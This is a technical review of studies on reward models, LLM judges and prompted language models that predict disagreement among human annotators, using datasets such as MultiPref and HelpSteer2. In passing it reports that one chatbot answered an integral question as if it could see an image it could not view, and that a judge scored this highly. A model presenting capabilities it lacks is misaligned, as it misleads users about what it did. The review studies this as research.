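The proof that two thresholds determine the variance assumes that each label comes from a randomly drawn person's opinion of the answer. This is true in the simulation. In the language-model experiments, however, Skywork or a DeepSeek judge gave each answer a single score, and the thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of these scores. An answer that scores between the thresholds is always labeled that way, even if half of all people love it and half hate it.

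The effect on the predicted variance can be large. Suppose two answers both score between thresholds of -1 and 1, and people prefer the first by 60 to 40. Means of 0.36 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 fit the votes, but give each answer only about a two-thirds chance of lying between the thresholds. Means of 0.0036 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.01 fit the votes equally well and put both answers between the thresholds with near certainty. The second solution has a lower total loss, so training pushes the predicted variance towards 0 for answers that divide people 60 to 40.

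The variance does not collapse in this way everywhere, because the network cannot predict the scorer's labels perfectly and the votes sometimes conflict with those labels. A conflict arises, for example, when nearly half of the annotators prefer an answer that scores below both thresholds to one that scores above both. In either case, a wider spread reduces the loss. The anchored variance therefore depends on how unpredictable the scorer's labels are and how often they conflict with the votes, as well as on disagreement among people.

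The variance's unit also depends on the scorer. For Skywork, it comes from the reward model's own scale. For the DeepSeek judges, it comes from a weighted sum of six marks, each from 1 to 10, for qualities such as factual correctness and clarity. A variance of 1 therefore means different things in the two versions, and in neither does it equal one squared point on the human raters' scale.

Fang and colleagues offer two more pieces of evidence that the anchored variance is meaningful. The first is that predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without anchors and less correlated with them. They take this to mean that anchoring separates an answer's quality from people's uncertainty about it. But a weak correlation doesn't show that the standard deviations are accurate, since random ones would be uncorrelated with the means. The true correlation can also be strong on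 a bounded rating scale. If most answers have mean ratings between 3 and 5, the maximum possible variance falls as the mean rises, so an accurate model would probably predict smaller standard deviations for better answers.

The other evidence comes from best-of-N selection, in which a preference model picks the best of N sampled answers. For 500 prompts, the researchers sampled up to 64 answers each from a small Llama model and scored them by a quantile of the predicted distribution, r + s * z, where z is negative for quantiles below one half. UltraRM-13b, a larger reward model, then judged the selected answers. Lower quantiles led to better selections, so answers with a high predicted standard deviation tended to be worse than their predicted means implied. Developers can use this to select better answers, but UltraRM-13b gives each answer a single score that doesn't record disagreement,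 so the same result would appear if the predicted standard deviation measured errors in the predicted mean instead of disagreement.

Ranking by quantile does not need a unit, because multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number multiplies every quantile by that number and leaves the order unchanged. A model can therefore select answers well whatever the scale of its predicted variances. To test variance calibration, researchers could take the anchors from people's ratings. HelpSteer2 contains ratings from 0 to 4 for the same answers that its annotators compared, so the labels "at least 2" and "at least 3" are available without an outside scorer. A model anchored to some raters' ratings would predict variance in squared rating points, and researchers could check its predictions against the other raters' ratings.

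## Reward models tested on several annotators per answer

To check a predicted variance against human ratings, researchers need several annotators' individual judgements of the same answers. Until 2024, public preference datasets either had one annotator per pair or combined the judgements before release. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and used them to test whether preference models can identify the pairs that people disagree about.

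### Two datasets with every judgement kept

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and four people judged each pair. Each could call the pair a tie or mark one answer as slightly or significantly better. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, two of the four were experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers.

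HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of answers, and three to five people rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned each person's ratings into preferences by subtracting the rating of one answer in a pair from the rating of the other. They counted a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one.

A pair of answers counts as diverging if the annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. Three votes for "slightly A" and one for "slightly B" don't make a pair diverging, but they would if one of the "slightly A" votes were "significantly A". In MultiPref, 39% of the pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24% do. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

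Annotators can diverge on a pair of answers even when most people prefer the same one. If 90% of people prefer answer A and 10% prefer B, a group of four annotators will include at least one person on each side 34% of the time, and a group of three 27% of the time. The shares of diverging pairs therefore depend on the number of annotators as well as on how much people disagree.

### Why the annotators disagreed

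Zhang and colleagues listed ten causes of disagreement based on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed about the causes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares of pairs with each cause add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | Whether to give a gold or silver necklace: 356 words or 53 |
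| Format | 20% | 32% | A comparison of two hot pots: a numbered list or headings |
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": a self-description or an imitated command prompt |
| Taste | 14% | 22% | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky": two different poems |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat |
| Refusal for safety | 16% | 0% | How to discipline a pet physically: an objection or a list of methods |
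| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | A sum in garbled spelling: a refusal or an attempt |
| One answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Both answers refuse | 20% | 0% | A loaded question about Latinos: two ways of rejecting the premise |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | A question on number theory: two different algorithms |

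They conclude that factors such as length, technical level and the reading of an ambiguous prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreements come from individual preferences. The exact shares are uncertain because the samples had only 50 to 100 pairs, which gives a share near 40% a standard error of 5 to 7 percentage points. The three labellers also agreed only moderately on what caused each disagreement (0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, on the same kind of scale as above). They inferred the causes from the texts, so they could mistake one cause for another. For example, an annotator who preferred the shorter answer may have done so because of an error in the longer one.

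*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that annotators differ in reliability. It estimates a reliability score for each annotator, averaging 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2. Most MultiPref annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs, so their scores may reflect a lack of data. Annotators with unusual preferences may also look unreliable. For example, if most annotators like long answers, someone who consistently prefers short ones will often be outvoted.

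The two datasets can't settle the dispute over noise and disagreement, because they don't contain repeated judgements of the same pair by the same person. A test of variance calibration doesn't need to separate the two, since rating variance includes both. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to hedge by marking down answers with high variance, because there is little reason to mark down an answer only because its raters were careless.

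Developers still tend to treat strong disagreement as a defect in the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset with three to five annotators per pair, excludes the most disputed pairs from training by the same rule as HelpSteer2-Preference. The stated reason is that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. The public release still includes these pairs, so other researchers can use them to test predictions of disagreement.

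### Standard models treat split and agreed pairs alike

Zhang and colleagues built standard preference models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each dataset. They trained one version of each model on the majority label and another on each annotator's label separately. They then measured how strongly the models favoured one answer on about 500 held-out pairs per dataset. For a Bradley-Terry model, the table shows the average probability the model assigned to the answer it preferred. For a regression model, it shows the average gap between the two predicted ratings.

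| Model | Agreed | Tied | Diverging | Strongly diverging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 78.6% | 66.3% | 79.8% | 82.0% |
| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry, all labels | 66.9% | 58.0% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.1% | 67.3% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley-Terry, all labels | 71.8% | 63.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer2, regression, majority labels | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
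| HelpSteer2, regression, all labels | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

In an agreed pair, no annotator rejected the majority's choice. In a tied pair, most annotators saw no difference. In a strongly diverging pair, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. This last group has only 74 pairs in MultiPref and 69 in HelpSteer2.

The models favoured one answer about as strongly in diverging pairs as in agreed ones. Their preferences were weaker for ties, so the gap between their scores narrows when two answers are similarly good, but not when annotators disagree about which is better. A Bradley-Terry model trained on every label should in principle learn the vote shares, which are close to 100% for agreed pairs and much lower for diverging ones. In practice, training on every label reduced its confidence by about the same amount for both kinds of pair. On MultiPref,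 the average probability fell from 78.6% to 66.9% for agreed pairs and from 79.8% to 66.3% for diverging ones.

The regression models did slightly better, with gaps about 13% to 15% smaller on diverging pairs than on agreed ones. But their gaps on strongly diverging pairs were as large as on agreed pairs. A chatbot trained with such a reward would learn to take one side of a dispute as readily as it learns to give an answer everyone prefers.

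### A model trained on ties and on strong and slight preferences

Zhang and colleagues' new model is a Gaussian reward model with a different loss. The earlier pairwise loss uses only which answer a person chose. The new one uses all five possible labels, by dividing the difference in reward between answers A and B into ranges:

- above 1.5: A is significantly better
- from 0.5 to 1.5: A is slightly better
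- between -0.5 and 0.5: a tie
- from -1.5 to -0.5: B is slightly better
- below -1.5: B is significantly better

The predicted share of annotators who give a label is the probability that the difference falls in that label's range. Suppose A's mean is 1 point higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the normal distribution predicts 24% for "significantly A", 52% for "slightly A", 22% for a tie, and 2% for the two labels that favour B combined. If both are 2, it predicts 43% for "significantly A", 14% for "slightly A", 13% for a tie, 11% for "slightly B", and 19% for "significantly B". A larger spread therefore predicts more strong preferences in both directions.

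The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the annotators' labels and the prediction:

loss = sum over labels of p * log(p / q)

where p is the share of annotators who gave the label and q is the predicted share. To avoid a predicted share of zero, the researchers add 0.05 to each of the five predictions and rescale them to add up to 1. If two annotators choose "significantly A", one "slightly A" and one "significantly B", the loss in the example is 0.69 with the small standard deviations and 0.32 with the large ones. Training therefore raises the predicted variance for this pair.

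During training, the model also includes a correlation k between how much people like one answer and how much they like the other, which reduces the variance of the difference. The researchers set k to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant they chose from 0, 0.5 and 1 using development data. If half the annotators call a tie and the constant is 1, then k is 0.5. If both standard deviations are 1, the difference then has a variance of 1 instead of 2. Two divisive answers that appeal to the same people can therefore keep high predicted variances even though most annotators see no difference between them. The tie share only roughly approximates a correlation, because people may also call a tie between two unrelated answers that happen to be equally good.

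Fixed boundaries also give the predicted variance a unit, which choices alone cannot do, because doubling all means and standard deviations changes the predicted shares of ties and slight preferences. On HelpSteer2, the unit is one rating point because the labels come from differences between whole-number ratings. On MultiPref, it is the distance between the boundaries for a slight and a significant preference, which has no equivalent on a rating scale.

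Even so, two details of the training probably make the predicted variances too small. The smoothing gives every label a probability of at least 4%, so the model can account for occasional dissent without a wide distribution. To match a label that 10% of annotators chose, it needs an unsmoothed prediction of only 7.5%. The researchers also replaced the normal cumulative distribution function with the logistic function because training was more stable. The standard logistic distribution has a variance of about 3.3, compared with 1 for the standard normal. If they did not rescale it, and they mention no rescaling, the model could fit the same labels with a predicted variance about a third as large as it would need with the normal function. Both details affect variance calibration but do little harm to the ranking of pairs by disagreement.

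For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier, again with a KL loss, to predict the share of annotators who give an answer each rating from 1 to 5. These predicted shares give a predicted variance in squared rating points.

### How well the models detect disagreement

The researchers tested the models on preference accuracy, which is how often a model gives the higher score to the answer an annotator chose, and on detecting diverging pairs. They measured detection by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair without diverging preferences. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

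For standard models, a small gap between the two scores counts as a sign of disagreement. For the Gaussian models, the sign is a low value of

|r_A - r_B| - lambda * (s_A + s_B)

where the researchers tuned lambda on 500 development pairs. For the classifier, they used the "joint probability" that annotators rate an answer 1 or 5. If this means the sum of the two probabilities, it is also high for an answer that everyone rates 5. The variance of the predicted ratings would not have this flaw.

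| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, majority labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Gaussian, earlier pairwise loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
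| Gaussian, KL loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier, KL loss | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The standard models were no better than guessing at finding diverging pairs. The new Gaussian model reached 0.615 on MultiPref without losing accuracy, and the classifier reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2 with slightly lower accuracy. These gains are real but modest, since at 0.615 a diverging pair still gets a lower disagreement score than a non-diverging pair nearly four times in ten.

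With test sets of this size, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the new Gaussian model's lead over the earlier loss on HelpSteer2 (0.582 against 0.573) is negligible. The classifier's larger lead suggests that ratings of individual answers contain information about disagreement that the difference between two answers' ratings does not. If one person rates two answers 1 and 2 and another rates them 4 and 5, the difference is the same, but they disagree about both answers.

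The comparison may also understate how well the earlier loss can perform. Its accuracy on MultiPref was only 53.3%, but Fang and colleagues trained a Gaussian model with a similar loss on vote shares from the same two datasets and found it about as accurate as Bradley-Terry, although they used other test sets. The new model also differs from the earlier one in several ways, including its use of ties, preference strength and a correlation term, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

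### Ranking pairs is not the same as predicting variance

AUROC depends only on the order of the disagreement scores. In the Gaussian models, tuning the constant lambda also hides errors in the size of the variance. If every predicted variance were a quarter of the correct value, every standard deviation would be half the correct value, and doubling lambda would restore the same scores. The model could therefore have the same AUROC as a calibrated one.

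The labels the models must predict are also noisy. If opinion splits 95 to 5 on half the pairs and 70 to 30 on the other half, and a pair counts as diverging when its four annotators do not all agree, then about 19% of the first group and 75% of the second will be diverging. A model that knew exactly which group each pair belonged to would have an AUROC of only 0.78. The models' results are less disappointing against such a ceiling than against 1, although Zhang and colleagues did not estimate the ceiling for their data.

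Three to five raters are also too few to estimate the variance for one answer, even where the average rating is usable. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of reward models that select among answers, compares individual annotators in HelpSteer2 with the others. It estimates the reliability of a single rating at 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.26 for coherence, where 1 is perfect.

HelpSteer2 could support a binned comparison of the classifier's predicted variances with the observed ones. A test set of 500 pairs contains 1,000 answers, enough for ten bins of 100. Even with three ratings per answer, sampling error in each bin would be about 10%. Zhang and colleagues had the data for this comparison but reported only accuracy and AUROC.

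### LLM judges pick winners and mark down hedged answers

Many developers use LLM judges to compare chatbots. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the prompt from Arena-Hard, a widely used chatbot benchmark, and counted how often it named a winner rather than a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.8% of the 178 pairs where annotators diverged and 73.1% of the 127 where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it did so in 57.3% of 147 diverging pairs and 64.6% of 298 agreed pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. For strongly diverging pairs, the figures were 76.0% on MultiPref and 65.0% on HelpSteer2.

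Zhang and colleagues argue that a good judge would call a tie when people are likely to disagree. Whether it should depends on what the verdict is for. If three of four annotators prefer A, a verdict of A correctly identifies the majority's choice. But the verdict would be the same if all four preferred A, so a developer who only counts wins will treat the two cases alike.

The judge also consistently favoured some ways of handling a disputed request over others. In diverging MultiPref pairs where one answer complied and the other refused, it chose the complying answer 68.4% of the time and the refusal 18.4% of the time, and otherwise called a tie. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 38 pairs, or a multiple of 38. When both answers refused, refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 76.7% of the time against those that did not, while refusals that plainly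 stated an inability to comply lost 70.7% of the time.

For ambiguous requests, a chatbot can ask what the user means or answer several interpretations at once. Zhang and colleagues collected both kinds of answer to underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that chatbots should not simply carry out. A judge that scored answers one at a time gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers covering several interpretations and 6.94 to clarifying questions. A developer who trains or selects chatbots by these scores will favour answers that cover several interpretations.

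The researchers then looked for the same problem in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by an LLM judge. They ran the rating classifier on answers from the five top-ranked chatbots, averaged its disagreement scores for each prompt, and read the 50 prompts (5% of the benchmark) with the highest averages. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. Eight other prompts were ambiguous. In six of these, a chatbot asked for clarification, and its answer lost in five.

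One of the most divisive prompts linked to an image of an integral and asked for a solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered a solution as if it could see the image, and the judge gave its answer 8 out of 10. GPT-4-Turbo replied that it could not view images and asked the user to type out the integral, and the judge gave that answer a 3.

The result for refusals is fairly strong despite the small sample. If the judge preferred complying answers less than 84% of the time in such cases, 21 out of 21 would be unlikely. Five losses out of six is much weaker evidence, since it is compatible with a true loss rate anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. The 50 prompts also don't show how accurately the classifier finds divisive requests. To measure that, the researchers would need to label a random sample of the other prompts and count how many involved refusals or ambiguity.

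### Rewards drawn from a diffusion model

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) predicts ratings with diffusion, a method better known from image generation. It can represent two camps of annotators, which a normal distribution cannot, and it does not require a fixed set of ratings as a classifier does. The researchers add random noise to the known ratings of an answer and train a small network to predict that noise from the noisy ratings and a frozen language model's representation of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. The result depends on the starting noise, so 32 different starts give 32 sampled rewards. Their mean can serve as an ordinary score, and their variance as a predicted variance.

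The version compared with human ratings was trained on 569,000 examples, with labels for some of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. Each example has one value per labelled attribute rather than separate ratings from several people. The samples therefore show how ratings vary among answers that the network represents similarly, and this variation can reflect what the network has failed to learn as well as disagreement among people.

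A test on questions with correct answers shows that the spread partly reflects gaps in what the model has learned. Wang and colleagues had the diffusion model choose among several solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and measured how often the runner-up's sampled reward exceeded the winner's. When they discarded the 30% of problems where this happened most often, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 57.0%. People's tastes have little to do with whether a solution is correct, so the overlap between sampled rewards on these problems mainly reflects those gaps.

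A setting called the guidance scale also affects the predicted variance. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the text and once without it, and the guidance scale multiplies the difference between the two predictions. A scale of 1 samples from the distribution the network has learned, while a larger scale exaggerates the effect of the text. Wang and colleagues use 7 because it gave the best score on RewardBench v2, a benchmark of answer choices (65.6%, compared with 57.6% at a scale of 1).

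Suppose that ratings overall follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the network has learned a normal distribution with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.5 for one answer. If the sampler followed the guidance formula exactly, a scale of 7 would give a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.125. The real sampler only approximates the formula, but a scale chosen for accuracy can still make the variance wrong.

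### Sampled rewards against repeated human ratings

Wang and colleagues compared the sampled rewards with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2, which they treat as running from 0 to 4. Helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43.5% of answers and formed separated clusters for 28.2%. They see the clusters as evidence that the distribution of opinions often has several peaks. In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on 45.6% of pairs, more than Zhang and colleagues' 39%, probably because the 45.6% includes pairs with only slight preferences.

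But with so few raters, clusters also arise by chance. Suppose 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people give an answer ratings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. This distribution has a single peak, but three randomly chosen ratings have an empty level between them 40% of the time. A share of 28.2% is therefore weak evidence of opposing camps.

The table compares the diffusion model with two simple baselines that predict the same distribution for every answer, one using the overall distribution of ratings and the other a normal distribution. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points ratings have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. Lower values are better.

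| Attribute and prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness, overall distribution | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Helpfulness, one normal distribution | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 |
| Correctness, diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness, overall distribution | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Correctness, one normal distribution | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |

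On helpfulness, the diffusion model is closest to the human ratings by all three measures. On correctness, it has the lowest Wasserstein distance, but the overall distribution of ratings is better by the other two measures, even though it is the same for every answer.

The distances are hard to interpret because of sampling error. In the single-peaked example above, a perfect prediction would have an expected L1 distance of 0.93 from three people's ratings, so 0.907 may be close to the best possible value or far from it. The measures also combine errors in the mean with errors in the spread, so the diffusion model could beat both baselines just by predicting higher ratings for better answers.

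The test for multiple peaks measures disagreement more directly. Wang and colleagues rounded the samples to the 0–4 scale and counted an output as having several peaks if the samples fell in separated regions. For helpfulness, outputs had several peaks for 37.6% of answers whose human ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. For correctness, the shares were 37.6%, 54.7% and 62.0%.

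Separated samples are thus more common where people disagree, but they are a poor way to detect disagreement about any one answer. Because most answers have ratings within one point of each other, nearly half of the helpfulness outputs with several peaks belong to answers on which the raters roughly agreed. Using the presence of several peaks to predict whether ratings differ by two points or more would give an AUROC of about 0.59. Zhang and colleagues' results on HelpSteer2 are in the same range, although they tried to detect disagreement about pairs rather than single answers.

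## Language models asked to predict how much people disagree

Training a reward model to predict variance takes many human judgements of the same answers. A cheaper option is to ask a general-purpose language model how people would judge an answer. Such a model has been trained on a great deal of argument and opinion, so its forecasts might be useful even where nobody has collected repeated ratings.

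### Stated and sampled distributions

A developer can get a predicted distribution from a language model in two ways. The first is to ask for percentages, such as the share of people who would rate an answer 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the model outputs 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, the predicted mean is 3 and the predicted variance is 1.2. The second is to ask for a single rating or label, run the same prompt many times and count the results. If the model picks answer A in six of ten samples, the predicted vote share for A is 60%.

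The spread of a model's sampled answers may not match the spread of people's opinions. Samples differ because the software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely word. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 80% and "B" 20% at a temperature of 1. A's share rises to 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 67% at 2. The variance of a yes-or-no vote with share p is p(1 - p), so raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the predicted variance from 0.06 to 0.22 without any change in people's opinions.

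All the samples also come from one model, so they resemble repeated ratings by a single person, which show that person's noise but not the disagreement between people. A model that reliably gives the majority's answer will give it ten times in a row, even if 40% of people disagree.

The wording of the prompt can make this worse. If the prompt asks how most people would label an item that splits them 60-40, a perfect model would give the majority's label every time, so its sampled variance would be 0. The prompt should instead ask for the label of one randomly chosen person, or describe a different person each time. Even then, a share of 60% estimated from ten samples has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

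### Testing sixty ways to ask

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, a study presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL, compared stated and sampled distributions under three reasoning settings:

- an ordinary chatbot model that answers directly
- the same model told to reason step by step before answering (chain of thought)
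- a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family

Ni and colleagues associate the reasoning models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program can confirm its answer, for example by running its code. They tested models of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, with and without five example items. They ran only 54 of the 60 combinations because sampling from the largest models cost too much.

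The five tasks each have two possible labels. In one, people judged whether a social media post was hate speech. In three others, they judged whether a post expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotions, with one task for each. In the fifth, which uses HelpSteer2, they chose which of two chatbot answers they preferred. Each item had at least four annotators. For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 items at random, plus 200 high-disagreement items on which at least two annotators, and between a third and a half of the total, chose the minority label.

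They used two main measures. Variance correlation, the correlation between predicted and observed variance, applies only to the random items. Distribution distance is the average gap between the predicted and observed share of annotators who chose a label. For example, predicting 80% when the observed share is 60% gives a distance of 0.2.

Stated percentages predicted disagreement much better than samples did. In 120 matched comparisons, they had the higher variance correlation 95% of the time, and the lower distance 92.5% of the time on random items and 98.3% on high-disagreement items. However, the models being sampled were asked for the label that most annotators would choose. On the high-disagreement items, sampling from the 70-billion-parameter model without reasoning or examples gave distances of 0.45 to 0.50, about what a model would get by giving the same label in every sample. The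 result is therefore strong evidence against sampling majority labels, but little evidence about sampling the opinions of simulated individuals.

The table shows results for stated percentages without examples. For the prompted models, each figure averages the results for the five sizes. The last column shows DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained on human vote shares. In each cell, the first number is the variance correlation on random items (higher is better) and the second is the distance on high-disagreement items (lower is better).

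| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Reasoning model | Trained DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.14 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.24 | 0.02 / 0.11 |
| Hate speech | 0.36 / 0.23 | 0.36 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.26 |
| Positive emotion | 0.18 / 0.29 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.17 |
| Negative emotion | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.33 / 0.26 | 0.53 / 0.19 |
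| Ambiguous emotion | 0.10 / 0.22 | 0.12 / 0.19 | 0.12 / 0.25 | 0.29 / 0.15 |

The prompted models' correlations are low, but the small number of annotators limits how high they could be. Suppose that for half the items, 5% of people would apply a label, and for the other half, 30% would. With five annotators per item, even a perfect model would have a variance correlation of only 0.64. Ni and colleagues do not estimate this limit for their datasets, so it is unclear how much the models could improve.

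Adding examples to the prompt often improved predictions about hate speech but increased the distance in every comparison on chatbot preferences. Larger model size improved predictions of the majority's label more reliably than predictions of the split on high-disagreement items.

### Whether reasoning training does harm

Ni and colleagues conclude that training with verifiable rewards makes models significantly worse at predicting disagreement when human variance is high. Their main evidence is that reasoning models won only 18% of 50 comparisons on high-disagreement items. On random items, reasoning models won 40% of the variance-correlation comparisons.

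The 40% and 18% figures match the full results only if a reasoning model has to beat both of the other settings to win. Three equally good settings would each win about a third of the time, so 40% is a respectable result and 18% is a poor one. On the high-disagreement items, the reasoning models did worse than ordinary models using chain of thought, with a lower distance in 11 of 50 cases, but no worse than ordinary models answering directly, with a lower distance in 25 of 50.

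On random items, the reasoning models had a higher variance correlation than chain of thought in 26 of 50 comparisons, so overall the two methods ranked items by disagreement about equally well. But on chatbot preferences, the reasoning models had a lower correlation in all ten comparisons. For a developer who wants to predict disagreement about chatbot answers, the chatbot result is more relevant than the average over all five tasks.

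To explain the difference, the researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1, the largest reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart, gave very different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 applied the annotation guideline as if everyone would interpret it the same way, while V3 took into account how people from different backgrounds might react. For example, R1 did not treat "the left" as a protected group under the hate speech guideline, but V3 allowed for left-wing readers who would find a post offensive. V3 predicted the higher variance in 87.5% of the cases. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and code makes a model focus on the objective parts of a prompt.

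This explains the poor results on high-disagreement items. But the researchers selected these items for their observed disagreement, so a model can do well on them by predicting a lot of disagreement everywhere. Predicting 50% for every item would give a distance of at most 0.17, while the prompted models all average 0.19 or more. V3's advantage in the cases the researchers read may therefore come from predicting higher variance in general, rather than from recognizing which posts divide people.

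The link to verifiable rewards is also uncertain, because the harm is clearest in models that learned by imitation. The four smaller reasoning models are distilled, meaning DeepSeek trained Llama and Qwen models to imitate R1's outputs without the same reinforcement learning. On high-disagreement items, these four had a lower distance than chain of thought in only 5 of 40 comparisons, while R1 itself had a lower distance than V3 with chain of thought in 6 of 10.

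Forcing models to reason for longer did not make their predictions worse either. The researchers did this by replacing the marker that ends a model's reasoning with the word "Wait". The changes in the predictions were rarely statistically significant, and most were small improvements.

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) provides separate evidence from ChaosNLI, the collection of sentence pairs with 100 votes each. It finds that long reasoning makes models good at choosing the top answer but poor at predicting the distribution of votes. The content of the reasoning accounted for about 99% of the variation in the accuracy of the final answer. These results fit the view that reasoning mainly determines which label ranks first, but they do not show whether verifiable rewards cause this pattern.

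### Small models trained on human labels

Ni and colleagues also trained two small language models, DeBERTa and ModernBERT, to predict the share of annotators who chose a label. They used 2,000 training items each for hate speech and emotions, and 1,250 for chatbot preferences. On hate speech, DeBERTa's variance correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best prompted model. DeBERTa also beat the best prompted model on all three emotion tasks, so a small model trained on a few thousand items with repeated labels can predict disagreement better than a far larger prompted model.

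The result again differed for chatbot preferences, where DeBERTa's correlation was 0.02 and the best prompted model's was 0.23. Yet DeBERTa's distance on the high-disagreement items was only 0.11, lower than any prompted model's, probably because it learned little about these pairs and predicted shares near 50% for most of them. A developer who looked only at the high-disagreement items would choose DeBERTa, even though it cannot tell divisive pairs from the rest.

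### Training a judge to state vote shares

Prompted models state percentages without having been trained to make them accurate. Li and colleagues trained LLM judges to predict vote shares, using either reinforcement learning on single simulated votes or supervised training on the shares themselves. The table shows the mean squared error of both methods and of simpler ones against held-out vote shares, for Gemma-2-9B and a second model. The Brier reward depends on the squared gap between the stated share and the vote, and the logarithmic reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge gave the actual vote.

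| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Stated share after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| Share of 10 samples | 0.125 | 0.192 |
| Share of 30 samples | 0.122 | 0.184 |
| Temperature-scaled probabilities | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Supervised training on shares | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |

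Tripling the number of samples barely reduced the error, so the sampled shares were wrong mainly because the model's probabilities did not match the votes. Training with the Brier reward reduced the error by 28% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen compared with the shares the models stated after reasoning. The logarithmic reward did less well. Li and colleagues think its heavy penalties for confident mistakes make training unstable.

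Expected calibration error improved less consistently. For Qwen, it fell from 0.169 with reasoning alone to 0.102 after training with the Brier reward, but for Gemma it was 0.087 before training and 0.088 after. These figures probably don't measure calibration to the vote shares. If the researchers had computed the table's Brier scores against all ten votes, those scores would exceed the mean squared error by the same amount for every method. For Gemma, the difference ranges from 0.018 to 0.039, so they evidently used one label per pair, perhaps the majority's. Measuring calibration against a majority label penalizes a judge for correctly predicting a 60-40 split.

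The experiment does not show that single votes are better training data than vote shares. The judge trained on single votes had ten times as many pairs, and Li and colleagues attribute its advantage to the greater variety. The training methods also differed. Supervised training treats the target number as text, so if the correct share is 0.7, the loss ignores that 0.6 is closer than 0.1, while the Brier reward takes this into account. A fairer test would use the same method for both kinds of label.

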